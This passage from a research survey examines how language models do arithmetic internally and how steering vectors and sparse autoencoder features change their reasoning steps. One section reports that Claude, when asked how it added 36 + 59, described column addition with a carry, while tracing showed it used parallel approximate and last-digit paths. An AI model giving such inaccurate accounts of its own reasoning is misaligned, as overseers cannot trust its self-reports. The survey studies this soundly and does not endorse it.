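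The probe directions are also nearly orthogonal. At layer 18, the only clear exception is the cosine and sine pair for period 20, which has a cosine similarity of −0.21. This result concerns activations, whereas the one from Balter and colleagues concerns weight updates. But the probe directions encode parts of a number, so their orthogonality isn't evidence about whether different procedures have orthogonal directions.

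### Steering changes the sum

Feucht and colleagues then used the probe directions to change the total. Suppose that r is the activation's original distance from the centre of the circle with period T. To steer towards a total of n′, they moved the activation to the coordinates

(αr cos θ, αr sin θ), where θ = 360° × n′/T

and did this on several circles at once. With α = 1, the edit only moves a point around its circle. "Four months after March" normally gives 3 + 4 = 7, or July, and steering the total to 6 should give June.

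On average, steering shifted the answers strongly towards the targets in all four tasks, but the effect varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The experiments also used α = 10, which put the activation ten times as far from the centre as normal. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of this amplification. If later layers used only the circles at layer 18, moving the point without amplifying it should be enough. Probably either other directions still carry the original total or later layers recompute it.

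As in the small networks, even perfect steering of this kind would change the answer but not the procedure. The edit replaces 7 with 6 after the model has done the addition, and the later layers convert the number to a month as usual. A procedure direction would have to change how the model adds, such as by making it count forward month by month or rotate around a 12-month circle.

The shared addition step also shows how a researcher could mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between procedures. The model adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons in months questions and ordinary sums, but the average activations for the two tasks surely differ, because the questions use different words and need different kinds of answer. A linear probe could presumably tell the tasks apart without error, and the difference of means would give a clear direction.

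### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues took the vector d that each neuron in layer 18 adds to the residual stream and measured the share of its length that lies in the subspace for the total, |Rᵀd|/|d|. A random vector would have a share of about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer, had a share above 0.4 for ordinary sums. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for the other tasks were among these 28.

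They then measured accuracy with these neurons set to zero, and with all the other neurons in the layer's feed-forward block set to zero instead:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one cycle. The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution, but the model still gets many answers right without them, so other layers must also contribute. When only the 28 remained, most of the additional errors on ordinary sums occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

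The neurons fall into groups by period. Each neuron's activation varies periodically with the total, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. For example, two neurons handle parity, and setting just those two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The six neurons with period 5 each write a vector in the plane of that circle. For 18 + 4, the sum of these vectors points roughly at 2, which is 22 modulo 5.

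These neurons can also multiply, because a neuron's activation in Llama is the product of two numbers, each computed from the input with its own weights. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one set of weights mainly to read the starting hour and the other mainly to read the offset. The Clock algorithm needs to multiply a function of one input by a function of the other to add angles. On ordinary sums, however, both sets of weights read both numbers, so it is less clear that the model uses the Clock algorithm there.

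### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had earlier studied similar neurons and concluded that language models do arithmetic without any single algorithm. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the last 16 layers were needed to get most answers right.

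Most of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One neuron, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder (for example, whether the first number is even) or to a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts that each rule covers, and 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one rule. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

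Partial rules can give an exact answer when enough of them overlap. Suppose the neuron for 150 to 180 is joined by three others, which raise the scores of even numbers, numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and numbers between 155 and 165. All four raise the score of 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, and no more than three do so for any other number. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score, although no single neuron has computed it.

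Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two kinds of ablation. In one, they switched off all the neurons that follow a particular rule. On prompts the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. In the other, they predicted which rules should matter for a prompt from only its numbers and correct answer, then switched off the neurons that best fit those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

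These experiments are good evidence that the neurons matter on the prompts where their rules apply, but weaker evidence that the model has no algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' small network, neurons also respond to sine and cosine waves of the inputs, so each one favours certain totals. Someone who didn't know about the trigonometry could sort these neurons into rules about ranges and remainders, and switching off those that favour the right answer would also cause errors. The ablations would therefore give similar results whether the neurons formed a loose collection of rules or were parts of a Clock algorithm.

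When Llama 3 8B got a prompt wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got one right. The errors don't come from a shortage of rules, since the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule covers. A trained network might have such gaps even if it approximates an ideal algorithm that has none.

### Parallel paths and a textbook explanation

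In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found something between a single algorithm and a bag of rules in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They traced which features led to an answer, and checked some of the results by changing the corresponding activations in the original model. They say the tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

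For 36 + 59, the tracing showed two parallel paths. One path approximates the total. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for totals near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a memorised table to map a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a total ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

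This method doesn't need a carry. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so any estimate that is off by less than 5 identifies the right sum. Column addition has to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 to get the tens digit.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described column addition: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. In their view, the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that adjusted its weights to produce right answers. The description is partly right, since both methods use the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. They found no sign of a carry, though the tracing is incomplete and could have missed one elsewhere in the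 model.

A model's description of how it added two numbers is a poor label for the procedure it used. If a researcher sorted activations by the method given in Claude's explanations, the resulting vector might separate different ways of explaining a sum and be unrelated to how the model adds.

The last-digit features work in many other settings, as the neurons in Llama do. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active on tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs, and academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

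### Waves, ranges and digits

Many of these findings could describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron with period 2 responds to even or odd totals, and Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a remainder rule. A neuron with period 100 might be active for totals from 25 to 75, which would look like a range rule on sums below 100. Claude's two paths fit the same pattern, since long periods give the approximate size of a total and the periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on its last digit.

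Calling the rules "unordered" doesn't separate the accounts either, because neurons contribute to the residual stream by addition, and the order of addition doesn't matter. The six period-5 neurons in Llama are just as unordered, although their vectors combine to point at the right remainder. Combining this way for every input would make them an algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 supports their view. Any combination of circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 repeats every 100, so a neuron that depended only on those circles would respond equally to results between 250 and 280. The model needs another signal to distinguish the hundreds, perhaps the part of the helix that rises steadily with the number.

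Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer a digit-based account of addition. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish the additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231 = 578. They replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70B model.

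They also examined the strongest neurons in each group and found rules like those in the bag of heuristics. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be pieces of digit circuits. This part of the study was small and relied on inspecting plots. The groups also average about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer, so they are far less specific than the 28 neurons in layer 18.

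The researchers' experiment with carries is the most useful for identifying the procedure. They inserted the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. If the units circuit passed its carry to the tens, the answer should change from 578 to 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. The last digit changed, but the tens digit mostly did not.

### A carry that varies smoothly

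In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest what form the missing carry might take. They had Qwen3-4B add sets of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes each answer one digit at a time from the left, so for each digit it has to predict the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet.

In a smaller sum, 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, for a total of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with this unrounded value. They argue that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of the value and then rounds down, so a true value of 0.98 can easily produce a carry of 1 instead of 0. This would explain why the model's mistakes are usually off by one.

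If Wen and colleagues are right, a carry resembles the approximate-size path in Claude more than it resembles the written 1 in column addition. Their account might also help explain why Dalton could read carries from Olmo 3 but could not change them by moving an activation between two typical values. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and much of Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from two-dimensional projections of the final layer.

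They also found that probes could read from the same activation both the correct digit and the wrong digit the model was about to write. As with the months questions Llama got wrong, the right information was present but did not determine the output.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons are general parts of a model's arithmetic, they should work in any format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. Llama 3 8B solved 97 per cent of a set of multiplication problems in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words.

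One study identified the most important neurons in each of three formats separately and selected those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance once the lists included about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing them hurt performance much more than removing random neurons.

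Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit across formats, and that the failures come from different activations within it.

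The recovery rates are weaker evidence of a shared computation than they seem, because both versions of a problem have the same answer. The transfer covers the later layers, where linear probes can already decode the answer, so the copied neurons may just carry the finished answer. That would work even if the model had computed the answer differently in the two formats.

The neurons overlapped across the three formats more than their rules did. When Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons in each format, only 31 per cent received exactly the same set of rule types in all three. The figure was 54 per cent for addition and 20 per cent for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher than chance, so the rules are somewhat consistent across formats. But a neuron that detects a range when a problem is written in symbols and a digit pattern when it is written in code is hard to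 describe as following one fixed rule. It may belong to a larger pattern that the list of rules captures only in part.

### A procedure made of partial methods

When several partial methods contribute to every sum, the term "the procedure" is ambiguous. It could mean the whole combination, in which case the tasks that Feucht and colleagues studied all use one procedure for addition, and there is no choice between procedures for the activations to encode.

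Alternatively, each partial method could count as a procedure, with several in use at once. The component along a direction could then measure how much one method contributes, so it would make sense to say that a model uses a procedure more or less strongly. Steering would change the balance between methods, and the errors would show which one had been weakened. For 36 + 59, weakening the last-digit path should lead to answers such as 93 or 96, and weakening the approximate path should lead to 85 or 105. But neither path can solve the sum alone, whereas rounding and long multiplication can each give the full answer to 49 × 51.

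A third option is to define a procedure by the dependencies among its intermediate results. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the result in the units column, whereas in Claude's method the last digit and the approximate size don't depend on each other. We can therefore distinguish the two by changing one intermediate result and observing what else changes, even though both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The carry experiment by Baeumel and colleagues is a test of this kind, and its result counts against ordinary column addition in Llama 3 8B. Such a test doesn't require a list of known procedures, so it could also characterise one that nobody has named.

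This definition also suggests that procedure directions are more likely to be among the signals that control what happens to a number than among those that represent it. In the patching experiments by Feucht and colleagues, the same total of 14 led to "14" in an ordinary sum and to "February" in a months question, so something outside the patched subspace must determine whether the model converts the total to a month. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar signal for the expression (4 + 5) * 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but other features that respond to the type of expression lead it to use the 9 in a further step and output 27.

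To look for such a signal in Llama, one could pair questions that use the same numbers, such as "six months after August" and "6 + 8 =", and subtract the average activation for the sums from the average for the months questions. One could then remove the part of this vector that lies in the subspace for the total and add the rest to the activations for an ordinary sum. If the model then answered "February" to 6 + 8, the vector would have switched on the conversion step without changing the addition before it.

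## Steering the steps of written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, researchers can see roughly which step it is on at each token, so they can look for directions that correspond to single steps instead of whole procedures. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for such steps, which they call primitive vectors, and added them to the activations of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to see whether it would take those steps more often.

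Many of their experiments use the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Nearest-neighbour search quickly finds a reasonable route by always going to the closest city not yet visited. In one of their six-city problems, a search starting from city 0 gives the route 0, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2, 0, with a length of 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195, which happens to be the shortest possible. With other distances the rule can give a poor route, because it may leave a distant city until last. A brute-force search computes the length of all 60 different routes, so it always finds the shortest.

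### From clusters to vectors

Lippl and colleagues started with five solutions written by Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with extra training on reasoning. They recorded Phi-4's activation at layer 17 of 40 for every token of these solutions. Then they sorted the activations into 50 clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each activation to the cluster with the closest average.

To interpret the clusters, they read the text around each cluster's tokens. They also had another model, GPT-4o, label each cluster from 50 sample tokens with 15 tokens of context on either side. One cluster covers tokens where the model picks the closest city. Others tend to come just before a new route or a sum of distances. A language model grouped the 46 clusters that had enough variety to label, and attributed eight of them to notation, punctuation or names rather than to any step of the search.

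Lippl and colleagues turned the clusters into vectors by adapting a method for extracting function vectors. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without instructions or examples. Researchers extract one by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads on worked examples of the task. They select the heads by patching each head's output into runs with scrambled examples. Lippl and colleagues ranked Phi-4's 1,600 heads this way on six word tasks, including opposites, plurals and English-to-French translation, and kept the top 35.

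They used the same 35 heads for every step of the route search. They averaged each head's output over all tokens in a cluster, using 100 responses from each of the two models, then averaged over the heads to get the cluster's primitive vector, v.

Adding αv to the residual stream at one layer for every token the model generates should then induce the step. The researchers did not select any of the heads for their effect on routes, so if the vectors work, it isn't because of a search for heads that produce the desired text.

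### Effects on the text

In the main comparison, the model received random example routes and then continued the solution while the researchers added one of six vectors. They tried six layers and a range of strengths, and measured six properties of the text.

They also tested whether the vectors merely make certain words more likely. In one control, they added the vector after the last layer, where it can only change the scores of possible next tokens, and subtracted the largest effect they could get this way. In another, they found the 100 tokens that each vector promotes most, built a new vector to promote those tokens, and injected it instead.

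| Step | Measure | Effect of the vector | After subtracting the effect at the output | Vector rebuilt from 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the rule | +56% | +33% | +21% |
| New route | Number of different routes | +144% | +74% | +62% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first sum | −87% | −45% | −72% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the answer | −82% | −64% | −16% |
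| Verify | Verification words | +707% | +516% | +72% |
| Compare | Comparison words | +1,104% | +1,060% | +2,459% |

All figures are relative to the model without steering, so an increase of 56 per cent would raise the share of nearest-neighbour routes from, say, 20 to 31 per cent. For each measure, a vector for the matching step had the largest effect of the six.

The result for nearest-neighbour routes is the most convincing because a program can check each route against the distances, regardless of the surrounding words. More than half of this effect remains after either control. The results for verification and comparison are weaker evidence because those measures only count words. For comparison, the vector rebuilt from tokens had more than twice the effect of the original.

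Each figure in the main column is the best result over all layers and strengths, so some of the effects are probably inflated. Testing a random vector across the same layers and strengths would give a useful baseline. The vectors also had side effects, so strengthening a step did not necessarily improve the search. At the setting that worked best for its own step, the nearest-neighbour vector reduced the number of routes by only 4 per cent. But the vectors for verifying and comparing cut the number of different routes by more than 95 per cent, and the vector for computing distances eliminated new routes altogether.

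Lippl and colleagues don't report whether steering helped Phi-4 find shorter routes. When they steered from the start of the answer, they stopped the model after 500 tokens, often before it had finished. The experiments therefore show that steering changes what the model writes and, for nearest-neighbour routes, how it builds candidates, but they don't show that it changes accuracy.

### Do the clusters track wording?

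The clusters come from activations on text, so they could reflect the words rather than the reasoning steps. One cluster is active mainly on the number that gives a route's total length, but the researchers noticed that a comparison usually followed. Adding the cluster's vector produced more comparisons, so the vector doesn't simply reproduce the token on which the cluster is active. However, activations in a language model also carry information about upcoming words, so this cluster might just reflect an upcoming phrase like "not better".

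The clusters for generating routes have the same ambiguity, but they are more relevant to procedures. In a set of clusters fitted to both models' solutions, one is active when the model lists cities during a brute-force search, and two others are active when it lists cities in any other kind of search. The model is listing cities in both cases, so the activation may reflect which procedure it is following. It may instead reflect the format, since Phi-4's brute-force solutions can label each route "Permutation" and write out the distances in a fixed pattern, which a cluster could easily detect.

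To compare the two models, Lippl and colleagues counted how often each cluster occurred in a response. Phi-4's responses to the route problem fell into two groups, one using brute force and the other making a random guess without improving it. Phi-4-Reasoning's responses were much more uniform. They usually began with the nearest-neighbour route from city 0 and then edited it. The model's accuracy was strongly related to how many edits separate that route from the shortest one, as we'd expect if it uses this method. Across tasks, Phi-4-Reasoning used more tokens than Phi-4 on verifying, recalling instructions and planning its final answer.

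The models differed in a similar way on 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Phi-4 tended to explore what follows if a variable is true, while Phi-4-Reasoning tended to explore what follows if a whole clause is true, and each approach had its own cluster.

These clusters for brute force and for the two approaches to 3-SAT are closer to procedures than any of the six vectors in the steering comparison, which don't include one for brute force. A fairly direct test of the steering claim would be to add a brute-force vector to responses that would otherwise start with the nearest neighbour, while keeping the format of the routes fixed.

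### Combining vectors

Lippl and colleagues also tested whether adding the vectors for two steps makes a model do both. They extracted one function vector for naming the last node of a path and another for choosing whichever of two nodes has the higher reward. The combined task shows two paths and asks which of their last nodes has the higher reward. For example, if one path ends at A, with a reward of 65, and the other at V, with a reward of 15, the answer is A. Adding both vectors let Llama 3 8B do this without examples about as well as it normally does with examples. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. Unlike the route experiments, this one showed an improvement in accuracy, though on a very small task.

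Adding the vectors worked here, but the sum can't specify the order of the steps, because v + w = w + v. Starting from 3, adding 4 and then doubling gives 14, while doubling and then adding 4 gives 10, yet both procedures would have the same vector sum. Some other part of the model, or the text it has already written, would have to determine the order.

The steered routes suggest that the sequence of steps comes partly from the model's existing tendencies. At its best setting, the nearest-neighbour vector also made the model start computing a distance, the natural next step, 35 per cent sooner. But the vector for computing distances did not lead back to choosing neighbours. A vector for one step can thus start a familiar sequence even if it does not contain that sequence.

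If a procedure's vector were the sum of its steps' vectors, procedures that share most of their steps would be far from orthogonal, even if the steps themselves were exactly orthogonal. For example, splitting 87 × 96 takes two multiplications and an addition, and rounding it takes two multiplications and a subtraction. If the vectors m, a and s for these three operations were orthogonal and had length 1, the procedures would be 2m + a and 2m + s. Their dot product would be 4 and each would have length √5, so their cosine would be 4/5 = 0.8.

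### Moving vectors between tasks

A vector for a step should work wherever the step occurs. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for naming the first or last node from a simple task on short paths. They then added them in a task that looks quite different, just after the model had written a route. The model became more likely to mention the route's first or last city next, depending on the vector, which is a fairly specific effect.

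The researchers also extracted vectors from solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and added them while Phi-4 worked on the route problem. Vectors for spatial reasoning and for planning the final answer both made Phi-4 write more routes, and a higher share of them were nearest-neighbour routes. Planning an answer to a competition problem has no obvious connection to choosing the nearest city, so the vectors may have shifted Phi-4 towards the general style of Phi-4-Reasoning, which already writes more nearest-neighbour routes than Phi-4.

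### Angles between the vectors

Lippl and colleagues use "compositional geometry" to mean that vectors can be added and subtracted. They don't report the cosines between their primitive vectors, so their work isn't evidence for or against near-orthogonality. The cosines might well be high, because each vector is a plain average of the same heads' outputs, with nothing subtracted. All the vectors therefore include whatever those heads output on every token of a solution.

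Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, report the angles between vectors that they interpret as different reasoning strategies. For each problem in a training set, they subtracted Llama 3 8B's activation on a plain prompt from its activation on a prompt that ended with "Let's think step by step". They then clustered these differences with k-means and used each cluster's average as a vector. The angles between the vectors were only 8 to 22 degrees (cosines of 0.99 to 0.93). The vectors are far from orthogonal largely because every difference includes the effect of the same added instruction.

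To steer the model, Kayan and Zhang projected its activation on a new problem onto each cluster average and added the sum of the projections. Accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K rose from 68 to 78 per cent with a plain prompt, and from 11 to 21 per cent with a prompt to answer immediately. They take the second gain as a sign that steering improves reasoning even when the model doesn't write out its steps. However, their comparison of output lengths leaves out this prompt, so a few extra written steps could account for the gain. Since the cluster averages are almost parallel, the method mostly varies how much of one common vector it adds, rather than selecting among strategies.

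### Steering strategies with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions, it finds

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients z are zero. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, will stand for one concept, so that steering with it has fewer side effects than steering with a difference of means.

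Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looked for features that control five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, checking an answer by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features, of which 50 can be active at once, on two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models. They discarded more than 99 per cent of the features by keeping only those that strongly promote keywords for a strategy, such as "another". They then tested the remaining features on 50 sample responses and chose the one that best induced each strategy.

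Three language models judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. The table gives the average success rate over both models and all five strategies, on AIME problems and on the science questions in GPQA:

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Making the keywords more likely | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction | 43% | 51% |
| Vector from contrasting examples | 62% | 72% |
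| Autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the features do more than promote keywords. In one example, making "another" more likely led the model to write "check m=another value" and carry on as before, whereas the feature led it to consider another approach.

This comparison rules out the explanation that the feature only promotes a short list of keywords, but the feature could still work by changing the probabilities of words in general. In the main experiments, the autoencoders are trained on the last layer, and the feature is inserted there too. After that layer, the model only normalises the activation and converts it into a score for each token, so the feature can act only by making some tokens more likely than others, across the whole vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, features from other layers beyond layer 20 also gave strong control, and those could affect later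 computation.

Steering that only changes a model's wording can still change its reasoning, because what the model writes next depends on the text so far. Fang and colleagues took responses that had reached a wrong answer, added "wait" to make the model continue, and steered it with a strategy that a separately trained model picked for each problem. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, the distilled Llama model corrected 33 per cent of its errors, compared with 21 per cent with "wait" alone. Across both models and three benchmarks, the average gain was 7 points. The steering therefore affected accuracy and not just style, but these results don't show whether the direction represents a strategy or a set of phrases that tend to start one.

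### Why sparse features may favour words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to suspect that apparent reasoning features track particular phrases, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They model an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the effect of the word "wait", and a part that varies with the problem and the phrasing. The cue lies along one direction, while the variable part is spread over many.

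In their model, the directions are orthogonal and the autoencoder minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The best coefficient for each direction is then the activation's component shrunk towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than that. With λ = 1, a cue word with a component of 3 along one direction keeps a coefficient of 2.5. If the variable part, which carries the reasoning, also has length 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each component is only 0.3, so the autoencoder drops all of them.

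A multiplication procedure could have the same problem. Solutions that round 49 × 51 and 87 × 96 use different numbers and corrections, but both contain the word "round."

Ma and colleagues then tested features that respond more to reasoning than to other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, another language model wrote text that activated them without containing any reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate them. No feature they examined passed all the tests.

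These findings are compatible with the success of Fang and colleagues, who tested steering rather than reading. A feature that detects the word "wait" doesn't reliably show that a model is backtracking, but adding the feature may well make the model write "wait" and then backtrack.

### A trained vector that mostly writes "To"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a vector that works by changing the words a model writes. They trained the vector by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, rather than extracting it from activations. They changed nothing else in the model, and trained a separate vector for each layer.

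In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent. Training all the model's weights raised it to 43.8 per cent, so the single vector achieved about half of that gain. Accuracy alone does not show that the vector represents mathematical reasoning.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with those the model uses to score each token, and it aligned best with the one for "To", at a cosine of 0.37. The vector had its largest effect on the first word of the answer, presumably because "To" begins sentences such as "To solve this problem, we first…". When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of every prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

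In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector promoted "Step" in the same position but raised accuracy much less, from 11.7 to 14.7 per cent. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector also disturbs every later token, while the word appears only once.

Vectors at earlier layers affect more than the opening word. The best single layer in Qwen reached 40.1 per cent, and supplying "To" recovers well under half of that gain. The vector at the second-to-last layer worked largely through the feed-forward block. Besides "To", it promoted words about process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in Python code. None of these effects identifies a particular procedure, and the training rewarded correct answers regardless of how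 the model reached them.

The study also shows that comparing vectors across layers can be misleading, because interventions that look unrelated where they are added can have similar effects later in the model. As the effect of an early vector passed through the model, it became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the end of the model, the average changes caused by vectors at all layers except the last had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The adapters that help predict brain activity show a similar pattern.

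### Supplying only the opening words

A vector for rounding would very likely make the model more likely to write the word "round". If a model given such a vector solves 87 × 96 by writing "Round 96 to 100", the vector may have changed only the first word, and the model then continued as it would if anyone had suggested rounding. In that case, the vector would be a direction for the word rather than for the algorithm, even though the model did round.

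A researcher can check this by running the model without the vector but with the opening words already in place. If it rounds as often as the steered model does, the experiment gives no reason to think that the vector does anything beyond producing those words. The control by Lippl and colleagues, which adds the vector after the last layer, has a similar purpose but may underestimate the effect of words, because it pushes on every token and one well-placed word can be more effective, as "Step" was in Llama.

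A vector and a word can produce the same result in different ways, so it is also useful to run the opposite test, which keeps the vector but makes the answer begin with neutral words or with "Column method". The vector should then lose its effect if it only influences the opening, but the model might still reach 8,700 − 348 if the vector changes the procedure. An even better test is to have the model give only the answer and to compare the probabilities of different wrong answers, since the vector can't then act through the words that introduce the steps.

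## Searching for procedures without naming them first

A researcher has to know about rounding already to build a vector for it, whether the vector comes from instructions, worked solutions or a cluster of tokens that someone recognises. In 2024 Andrew Mack proposed MELBO (mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours), a search that doesn't specify any behaviour. It looks for vectors that change a model's later activations as much as possible. A person then reads the steered model's output to find out what each vector does.

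### Maximising the change in later layers

Mack adds a vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early layer, typically layer 8. The search measures the effect at a later layer, typically eight layers before the end. If z_t(θ) is the later activation at token t, then for a single prompt the search maximises

Σ over t of |z_t(θ) − z_t(0)|^p, with the length of θ fixed at R

The exponent p is usually 2. A value of 4 favours vectors that have a large effect on a few tokens over those with a moderate effect on many. Gradient ascent adjusts θ while the model's weights stay the same. The formula doesn't refer to any answer or style of solution.

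The search has to fix the vector's length, R, because a longer vector could nearly always cause a larger change. If R is too small, the output stays the same, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack found a useful range in between for most prompts, but the range can be narrow. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student replication with 128 vectors in Llama 3.2 1B, the text began to lose coherence above a length of 0.55 and was mostly nonsense above 0.9, with the most interesting behaviour at about 0.7. The students found vectors that made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, but they didn't report an arithmetic test.

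Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, so different random starting points can lead to different vectors. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, Mack requires each new one to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. Because the search imposes this orthogonality, it is not evidence that a model's procedures have orthogonal directions.

When random vectors of the same length had any effect, they mostly made the model reword its usual output. Mack had the impression that random vectors didn't produce meaningfully different text at any length. This is probably because trained networks dampen random disturbances from layer to layer. If so, a vector whose effect survives many layers must lie partly along directions that those layers respond to.

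### From 11 to 63 per cent

Mack tested the search on problems that define two sums and ask for their product, such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 2 + 7, what is a × b?" The model was Qwen-1.8B, a base model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each prompt included a solved example that gave only the final answer. The model copied this format and got 11 per cent of the test problems right.

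Mack then trained 32 vectors on one such prompt. Seven of them made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent.

Mack presents that vector as an example, without giving a rule for choosing it or the accuracy of the other six, so the 63 per cent figure doesn't show what a typical vector achieves. If Mack picked the vector for its test accuracy, some of the gain may be luck. The scoring was fairly generous, since an output counted as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in one of three set phrases. This rule accepts outputs like the one on the training prompt, where the steered model guessed wrongly before working out the right answer.

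The search needed only one prompt to find a useful behaviour that its objective didn't specify. But step-by-step working was already well known in 2024, so Mack could easily recognise it. The vector made the model write down 11 and 9 before multiplying them. This isn't a new arithmetic algorithm, and it doesn't show how the model computed 11 × 9. Mack also didn't test whether a few opening words would have had the same effect.

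### Training hundreds of vectors at once

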